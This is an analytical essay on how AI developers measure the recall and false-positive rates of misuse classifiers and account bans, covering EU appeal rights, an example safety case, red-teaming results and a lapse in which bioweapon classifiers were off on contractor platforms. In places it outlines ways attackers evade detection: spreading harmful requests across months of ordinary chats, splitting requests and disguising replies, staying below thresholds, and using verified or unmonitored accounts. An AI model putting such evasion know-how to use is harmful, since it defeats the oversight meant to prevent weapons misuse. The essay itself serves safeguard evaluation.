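Article 20 would have helped Hanson, because an appeal decided solely by software does not comply with it. It may not help someone banned from a chatbot. Private conversations are not distributed to the public, so a service that offers only those would probably not be an online platform. A catalogue of chatbots made by users, such as OpenAI's GPTs, looks much more like one. The duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply only if the company acted because of information the user provided, so they may not cover a ban for opening an account in the wrong country.

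In August 2026 the EU classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The extra duties begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the EU will ever designate the chat function separately. The designation does not by itself give users a right to complain about a ban, because Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms, not search engines.

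The designation could still help outsiders study the problem. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI for work on risks to society. These include risks to fundamental rights, so a researcher could ask for a random sample of bans, though OpenAI might object that bans from the chat function fall outside the designation.

Anthropic says its EU user numbers were well below 45 million in the six months to October 2025, so it does not have the extra duties. Some of the basic duties don't cover everything Claude does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Its overview describes Anthropic's classifiers and mentions action against accounts but gives no error rates, and the detailed figures are in a separate spreadsheet. An error rate for those features would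 not necessarily apply to Anthropic's bans as a whole.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. If OpenAI takes two actions over one piece of content, it reports both. It also counts warnings as suspensions of service, so dividing reversals by suspensions would mix people who had lost access with people who had only received a warning.

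### How the rights work in practice

Social media platforms have had these duties for longer, and their record is not encouraging. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear disputes under Article 21, covers six social media services and no AI chatbots. By March 2026, people had sent it more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It had decided fewer than 150 of those after seeing the content, because the platforms usually could not or would not supply it.

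The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, but the platform does not have to comply. Across all types of dispute, the centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine, or 88% counting default decisions. Users choose which cases to bring and platforms largely determine which ones the centre can check, so these figures do not show how often platforms are wrong.

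The duty to publish error rates has also produced weak evidence so far. New reporting templates require accuracy, precision and recall, the same measures that an AI company would need to publish. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight platforms produced with these templates. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy in moderating users' content but only 0.15% recall. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall.

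Facebook reported a precision of 96%, along with about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in six months. If 4% of those actions were wrong, that would be nearly seven million mistakes. Precision also depends on how it is measured. If a company counted every decision as correct unless a user successfully appealed, its reported precision would be far too high. By that method, Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 would have a precision of 99.6%.

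### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whether or not a chatbot is a platform. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on it must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

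Two questions determine whether this covers a ban. The first is whether losing the account is significant enough. It probably isn't for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals, but a freelance programmer who can no longer serve clients has a stronger case.

The second question is whether the decision was solely automated. A company could have staff approve every ban, but someone who approves hundreds an hour adds little to the classifier's decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A banned user could argue that the same applies to a misuse score that reviewers nearly always follow. To respond, the company would need to know how often its reviewers disagree with the classifier, and how often they are right when they do.

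## How much detection a safety case can claim

A developer can catch almost every attacker in a test by setting the threshold low enough, but it could not run a service that way because it would flag or ban a huge number of innocent people. The number of false positives it will accept determines the threshold and therefore the recall, or share of attackers caught. A safety case can claim at most that recall, and every later step (the rule for combining flags, the review and the penalty) can lower the figure.

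### Recall from the first flag to the ban

In the example with 100 million accounts, the first detector catches 90% of malicious accounts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second classifier keeps 90% of those, and reviewers ban 83% of the malicious accounts that reach them. Suppose that one banned attacker in five then opens a new account and carries on undetected. The share of attackers stopped is:

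90% × 90% × 83% × 80% = 54%

The table repeats the calculation for four thresholds of the first detector. The second classifier sends 1% of the innocent accounts it receives to reviewers, who ban 17% of them.

| False positive rate of first detector | Recall of first detector | Attackers banned | Attackers stopped | Innocent users banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50% | 37% | 30% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 75% | 56% | 45% | 17 |
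| 0.1% | 90% | 67% | 54% | 170 |
| 1% | 97% | 72% | 58% | 1,700 |

A company that will accept at most 100 wrongful bans has to use one of the first two thresholds, so it can claim to stop at most 45% of attackers. Quoting the 90% recall from the third row with the 17 wrongful bans from the second would be misleading. The lowest threshold may also be impractical because it would send reviewers almost 11,000 accounts, more than a team of ten can read in a month.

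Multiplying the rates is correct only if the company measured each rate on the attackers who reach that step. If it tested the steps separately, it doesn't know whether they miss the same attackers. In the worst case, the two classifiers and the reviewers all miss different attackers, so their miss rates of 10%, 10% and 17% add up to 37%. The company could claim only that it bans 63% of attackers, not 67%.

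The rule for combining flags can matter more than any of these rates. In the earlier example, the three-flag rule caught 95% of attackers with ten malicious conversations and none of those with two, so the developer must say how long it expects an attack to take. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company expects a non-expert who wants to make a biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. A three-flag rule would offer little protection against that person.

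### How the example safety case counts bans

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, is the most detailed public account of how a developer could use bans to estimate risk. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that the expected harm from misuse of an AI assistant stays below a set level. The attackers are novices who work alone and have less than $30,000 to spend.

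The developer first gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes to get them answered. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their time. It doesn't enforce the bans, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be erratic.

The developer determines the size of the penalty in a separate test, by measuring how long a second red team takes to get new accounts despite the identity checks. Some methods would be illegal for the testers to use, so experts estimate how much time those would save a real attacker.

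The developer then enters the total delay into an *uplift model*, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that already exists without it. The central equation is:

P_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unprotected(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker has completed, *Q* is the number they could complete per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the extra time they spend evading the safeguards, including time lost to bans. *P* is the probability that an attacker succeeds after a given time. In the equation, an attacker facing safeguards makes the same progress as one using an unprotected assistant, but takes longer. Some attackers will give up before they finish, and the model uses experts' estimates of how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

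Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack requires 60 requests and an attacker can make two a day, so it takes 30 days without safeguards. Getting around the model's refusals and classifiers adds 12 days. The attacker is also banned six times and needs three days to get each new account, which adds 18 days and brings the total to 60. If the time attackers are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, 37% would finish without safeguards and 25% would finish with only refusals and classifiers. Adding bans cuts the share who finish to 14%.

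Now suppose the developer raises the threshold to protect innocent users, and so bans the attacker only twice. The attack then takes 48 days, and 20% of attackers finish it, about 50% more than before. Reducing false positives has raised the estimate of catastrophic risk, even though the model and the attackers are the same.

### No limit on false positives

The example safety case sets no limit, in its main text or its six appendices, on how many innocent users the developer may flag or ban. The appendices cover fixing newly found weaknesses, choosing and paying the red team, designing the harmful requests and simulating a sudden failure of the safeguards. The developer designs the safeguards for the test to "maximally reduce" the red team's success, so an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score.

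This doesn't invalidate the argument, since a safety case has to show that risk is low, not that the product is useful. But a real developer will have a limit on false positives, whether it writes one down or discovers it through complaints. If it tests strict safeguards and then loosens them before launch, the test results no longer apply.

In the example safety case, the developer already has to argue that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones users will face, which would rule this out. Apart from testing bans separately, the only exception is how often the developer fixes weaknesses, and the safety case includes a justification for it. A developer could therefore add a false positive limit without changing the structure of the argument. It would set the limit first, find the threshold that meets it, and run both red-team tests at that threshold.

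Fixing weaknesses quickly makes this harder. The hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered *jailbreaks*, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Each update could catch a new attack but also flag more innocent requests, as happened when Anthropic added a classifier for one technique to Claude Fable 5. To stay within its limit, the developer might have to raise the threshold, which could let older attacks through again. It should repeat some old attacks after each update to check whether they are still caught.

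### What other frameworks ask for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, sets out five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute's summary of these steps does not mention false positives, though the first step would be a natural place to include them. For example, a developer could require its safeguards to prevent a model from helping with cyberattacks while flagging no more than 0.1% of innocent accounts.

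Google DeepMind's research agenda also relies on red-teaming when a model is capable of causing harm. A safety case that relied on the cyber probe Google selected for Gemini would have to use the probe's recall at the threshold Google chose, including its 58% recall on disguised attacks.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to what is needed. It recommends that developers publish their safeguards' performance in each category of biological risk and their false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends assessing each major version of a service separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. But it notes that current evaluations concentrate on the model's own safeguards and do not cover access controls or monitoring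 after release. Account bans depend on both, so a developer could follow current practice and still have no evidence about its bans.

In Anthropic's February report, the argument about biological weapons instead depends mainly on classifiers that block dangerous replies in real time, and on the rarity of jailbreaks that work across many questions without making the model's answers much worse. The company concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

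### Why finding no attackers proves so little

Once a service is running, the developer needs to know what share of real attackers it catches. It can count the ones it has caught, which in the example are the 810 malicious accounts still flagged after the second classifier, assuming investigators have confirmed them all. But the attackers it missed are somewhere among almost 100 million unflagged accounts.

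Suppose staff review 100,000 of those accounts at random and find no attackers. If a share *p* of the unflagged accounts is malicious, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the company can be 95% confident that the share is no higher than 3/*n*. This limit, known as the *rule of three*, also applied earlier to false positive rates.

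Here the upper limit is 3 in 100,000, which on a service with 100 million accounts is 3,000 missed attackers. The company has proved only that its recall is at least:

810 / (810 + 3,000) = 21%

The true recall in the example is 81%, but the company could not tell that from its review. If reviewers recognised only 83% of the attackers they saw, the upper limit would rise to about 3,600, and the recall the company could prove would fall to 18%.

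To prove a recall of 80%, the company would have to show that it had missed no more than about 200 attackers. That would take about 1.5 million reviews without finding an attacker. At ten minutes per review, the work would occupy 130 full-time staff for a year.

Even then, the company would probably fail, because it has actually missed 190 attackers and a random sample of 1.5 million accounts would contain about three of them. The chance of finding none is about 6%. If the reviewers found three, the company could claim a recall of at least 61%.

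Reviewing the most suspicious unflagged accounts first would find more attackers per hour, but it would not solve this problem. If staff reviewed 100,000 of the million accounts that discuss computer security and found nothing, at most 30 attackers could remain among that million. The other 99 million accounts could still contain thousands. The company might have good reasons to think they don't, but its sample would not support that conclusion.

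The company also cannot estimate recall from the cases it has solved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company discovered and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are useful evidence of what attackers attempt, but they cannot show how many operations Anthropic missed, because they include only those it stopped. If the number of cases rises, Anthropic may have become better at detection, or there may be more misuse.

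Attackers discovered in some other way would be better evidence. If police investigations identified 50 people who had used a chatbot to plan attacks, the company could check how many it had already flagged. If it had flagged 40, that would suggest a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. But the people police catch may be unusually careless, in which case a classifier would probably catch them more easily too.

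### What red-teaming can measure

Testers can get around the rarity of real cases by staging attacks themselves. Suppose the company pays 200 testers to attack the live service from accounts that look ordinary, and its two classifiers flag 162 of them. The measured recall is 81%, and the company can be 95% confident that the true recall for attackers like these is at least 76%. This is a better lower limit than the company would get from 1.5 million reviews of unflagged accounts.

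However, this lower limit accounts only for chance, not for differences between the testers and real attackers, which could matter far more. Alfano and colleagues compared two automated red-teaming methods on the same 100 harmful cybersecurity tasks, against the same model with the same defences. An existing method, PAIR, succeeded on 54% of tasks with up to 256 queries per task. The team's own method, which could go back and try another approach after a refusal, succeeded on 84%. A developer who had used only PAIR would have thought the safeguards were much stronger than they were.

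Human testers also differ in what they find. Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers through a bug bounty. No single jailbreak from the programme produced detailed answers to all eight target questions. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The example safety case deals with this by requiring testers who are better at evading safeguards than the novices it covers. The developer pays contractors a bonus for success, replaces those who do much worse than the others, and excludes anyone who owns its shares. If the testers are more skilled, the developer will catch more novices than the test suggests, so the estimate is cautious for novices, though it would not be for a criminal group with years of experience.

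Testers also have to behave like real users over time. A tester who sends only harmful requests will quickly accumulate flags, but an attacker might spread the same requests over three months of ordinary conversations. If the developer divides flags by total activity, the attacker's flag rate could be low enough to escape review. Staged attacks should therefore include harmless conversations, and some should last as long as the attacks the developer worries about.

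Red-teaming is the best available measure of recall, but it doesn't measure how often a detector flags innocent users. That false positive rate has to be measured on real traffic at the same threshold. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues correctly set the thresholds on ordinary conversations before the red team attacked. Their results are for individual exchanges, though, and a safety case that relies on bans needs both recall and the false positive rate for accounts.

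### Whether bans deter attackers despite low recall

A ban might be worth including in a safety case even if the company catches few attackers at any one time. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each week of detecting and banning someone working on a weapon. Over a 20-week project, the chance of at least one ban is 88%. Recall over a whole project can therefore be high even when weekly recall is low, provided that the attacker needs the service for that long and the chance of detection each week is independent of the other weeks.

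How much this helps depends on how hard it is for the attacker to replace a banned account. On average, the attacker in this example gets banned twice. If a new account takes a day to obtain, the bans add two days to a 140-day project. If it takes a month, they add two months, and many people might give up. This is why the example safety case separately tests how hard it is to replace an account. The company can make this harder through strict identity checks, but it can't assume it is hard just because its rules say a ban is permanent.

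Making bans harder to escape also makes false positives more harmful. A wrongly banned programmer who can easily open another account loses an afternoon, but one permanently excluded by passport number could lose clients. The company should therefore require stronger evidence before banning anyone, but this higher threshold lowers recall, which offsets some of the added deterrence.

Bans could also discourage people from trying at all, which would reduce the number of attempts each year in the uplift model. But there is no obvious way to count people who considered using a chatbot for an attack and decided against it. They may also have switched to an open-weight model, in which case the developer's risk has fallen but the public is no safer. A developer can mention this effect but should not rely on it to bring the estimated risk below the limit.

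### Relying on blocked replies instead

A developer's safety case could rely on blocking dangerous replies as the model produces them, rather than on bans. A blocked reply usually harms an innocent user much less than a ban, so the developer can set a lower threshold for blocking and accept more false positives. This is a good reason to make blocking the main safeguard, which is roughly what Anthropic does for biological weapons.

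Blocking has a false positive limit too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, high refusal rates and computing costs made Anthropic's first weapons classifiers less practical to deploy. The limit may be a hundred times higher for blocks than for bans, but the safety case still has to use the recall at the threshold that meets that limit.

Blocking alone also lets an attacker keep trying. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer may not be much use, and an attacker who needs 50 would have to make about 5,000 attempts, unless they found a jailbreak that worked every time. Banning people who make thousands of blocked requests would help stop this kind of attack, and it could be fairly safe for innocent users, few of whom would keep trying after so many blocks.

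The answers that get through may also be poor. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that break up requests and disguise the replies. The model answered 74% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the attacks is a reason for caution, since someone might find a third that reduces accuracy less.

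An argument that relies on blocking needs evidence that jailbreaks are rare in practice. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has had more than 100 people a month searching for them. It also hires firms to look for jailbreaks on sale in hidden parts of the internet. As of February 2026, it knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. Its searches of private forums found nothing, which the company acknowledged could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the searchers couldn't get into the right places. The company also took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks its own testers found.

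Checking conversations afterwards could also provide evidence. In 2025 Anthropic said this offline monitoring could find jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discover them. In the February report, the company said it had put less emphasis on this work for biological risks because the results had not been actionable enough. That may have been a sensible use of staff, but it left the company with less information about attacks its classifiers had missed.

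### Whether verified access allows stricter thresholds

If people whose legitimate work looks like misuse can verify their identities, a company could be stricter with everyone else. In the earlier example, the three-flag rule catches about 18,850 innocent users, of whom 18,800 are researchers. If all the researchers verified and were exempt from the rule, the company could require only two flags and still catch fewer innocent users, about 10,800.

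The stricter rule, which requires two flags instead of three, would raise recall considerably for short attacks. If the classifier catches half of all malicious conversations, someone who has three of them would have a 50% chance of reaching two flags but only a 12.5% chance of reaching three. For someone with ten malicious conversations, the stricter rule would raise the chance of reaching the threshold only from 95% to 99%.

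These gains depend on two conditions. The first is that at least 82% of the researchers verify. Below that share, the two-flag rule would catch more innocent people than the three-flag rule does now. Many researchers can't or won't complete the checks.

The second condition is that few attackers get hold of verified accounts. If the company could not detect attackers using these accounts, the benefit against attackers with ten malicious conversations would disappear once more than about 4% of them had one. Anthropic considers it unlikely but not implausible that attackers would get such accounts, and it expects to grant more exemptions over time. By February 2026, it had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company from its biological weapons classifiers, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Since November 2025, it has exempted only those employees of large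 organisations who need an exemption, which reduces the number of exempt accounts an attacker could steal.

Verified access can therefore improve the trade-off, but a developer cannot apply the higher recall to all its users. It needs separate recall estimates for ordinary and verified accounts, weighted by the share of attackers it expects in each group.

### When an estimate stops being valid

A recall estimate applies to a particular threshold and a particular group of users. Suppose the company in the example receives complaints and cuts the first detector's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. Wrongful bans fall from 170 to 17. But the first detector now misses 250 attackers instead of 100, and the share of attackers stopped falls from 54% to 45%. The company may have made the right choice, but it can no longer claim 54% in its safety case.

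After Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, any earlier estimate of their recall would no longer have applied. Anthropic also says the model's cybersecurity classifiers may change in response to feedback, and that a wider safety margin makes it more confident of catching harmful requests. A narrower margin should therefore make it less confident, unless the classifiers have also improved.

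Only a new test can show how a change has affected a model's refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they should always answer. Over about three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts, without refusing more of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. A test result from three months earlier could therefore have overstated or understated how often a model refused dangerous prompts.

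Anthropic says it generally runs a new bug bounty before it deploys significant changes to its classifiers. A developer should treat a large change of threshold as significant, even if the classifier stays the same. The example safety case includes a simulation of what happens if safeguards suddenly fail, in which risk takes three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appears. Before loosening a threshold, a developer could also run this kind of simulation to see how much risk the higher threshold would add and how quickly.

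Exempting a group from detection can invalidate an estimate even if the threshold stays the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of flagged messages, so staff could find those messages later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

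Anthropic's February report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its estimate from "very low" to "low". Fifty thousand people is a tiny fraction of Claude's users, but attackers don't choose their accounts at random. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with a contractor during that period. If a tenth of the attackers in the running example used a route with no detection, the share stopped would fall from 54% to 48%, however few people used that route.

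Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise misuse. Because some of the contractors were red-teaming, Anthropic could estimate the model's recall from the share of their known attacks it flagged. The Next Web does not report an estimate.

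A developer can catch some of these gaps by testing every route to its model. Anthropic regularly sends the same prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to confirm that the classifiers block the same content on each. This test can find gaps only on the platforms it includes, and in February it apparently did not include the contractors' platforms.

### What an honest claim should include

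A reader can judge a claim about detection only if the developer states the unit, the threshold, the limit on false positives, the test population, the date and the confidence bound. The table shows how the company in the running example could report its bans, using the 0.1% threshold and a test with 200 staged attackers.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Accounts, over 30 days |
| Threshold | A first-classifier score of 0.8, then a second classifier and human review |
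| False positive limit | At most 0.1% of innocent accounts flagged by the first classifier, and at most 200 wrongful bans |
| Test population | 200 paid testers without specialist training; false positives measured on live traffic; verified users and contractors excluded |
| Date | November 2026, valid until the model, threshold or exemptions change |
| Confidence bound | 134 of 200 testers banned, or 67%; at least 61% with 95% confidence |

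The company should use the 61% in its risk model, not the 67%, and then allow for attackers who return after a ban. If a fifth of banned attackers return, it can claim to stop about 49% of attackers like its testers. It should make no claim about verified users or contractors until it has tested those groups.

Reflection AI reports the false positive limit and the kind of data with its main result for Iris, its cyber probe, but it measures recall per chunk and sets the limit per session. A safety case about users would need both figures per account.

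False positive rates also need a confidence bound. Many models in SecureBio's test answered all 144 harmless prompts. By the rule of three, a model with that result could still refuse about 2% of such prompts, which is 20 times the false positive rate of the detector in the running example.

Publishing the exact threshold could help attackers stay just below it. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant outsiders for review and publish a redacted version. A company could give the threshold to an auditor and publish the other five details, along with the auditor's confirmation that the tested threshold is the one in use.
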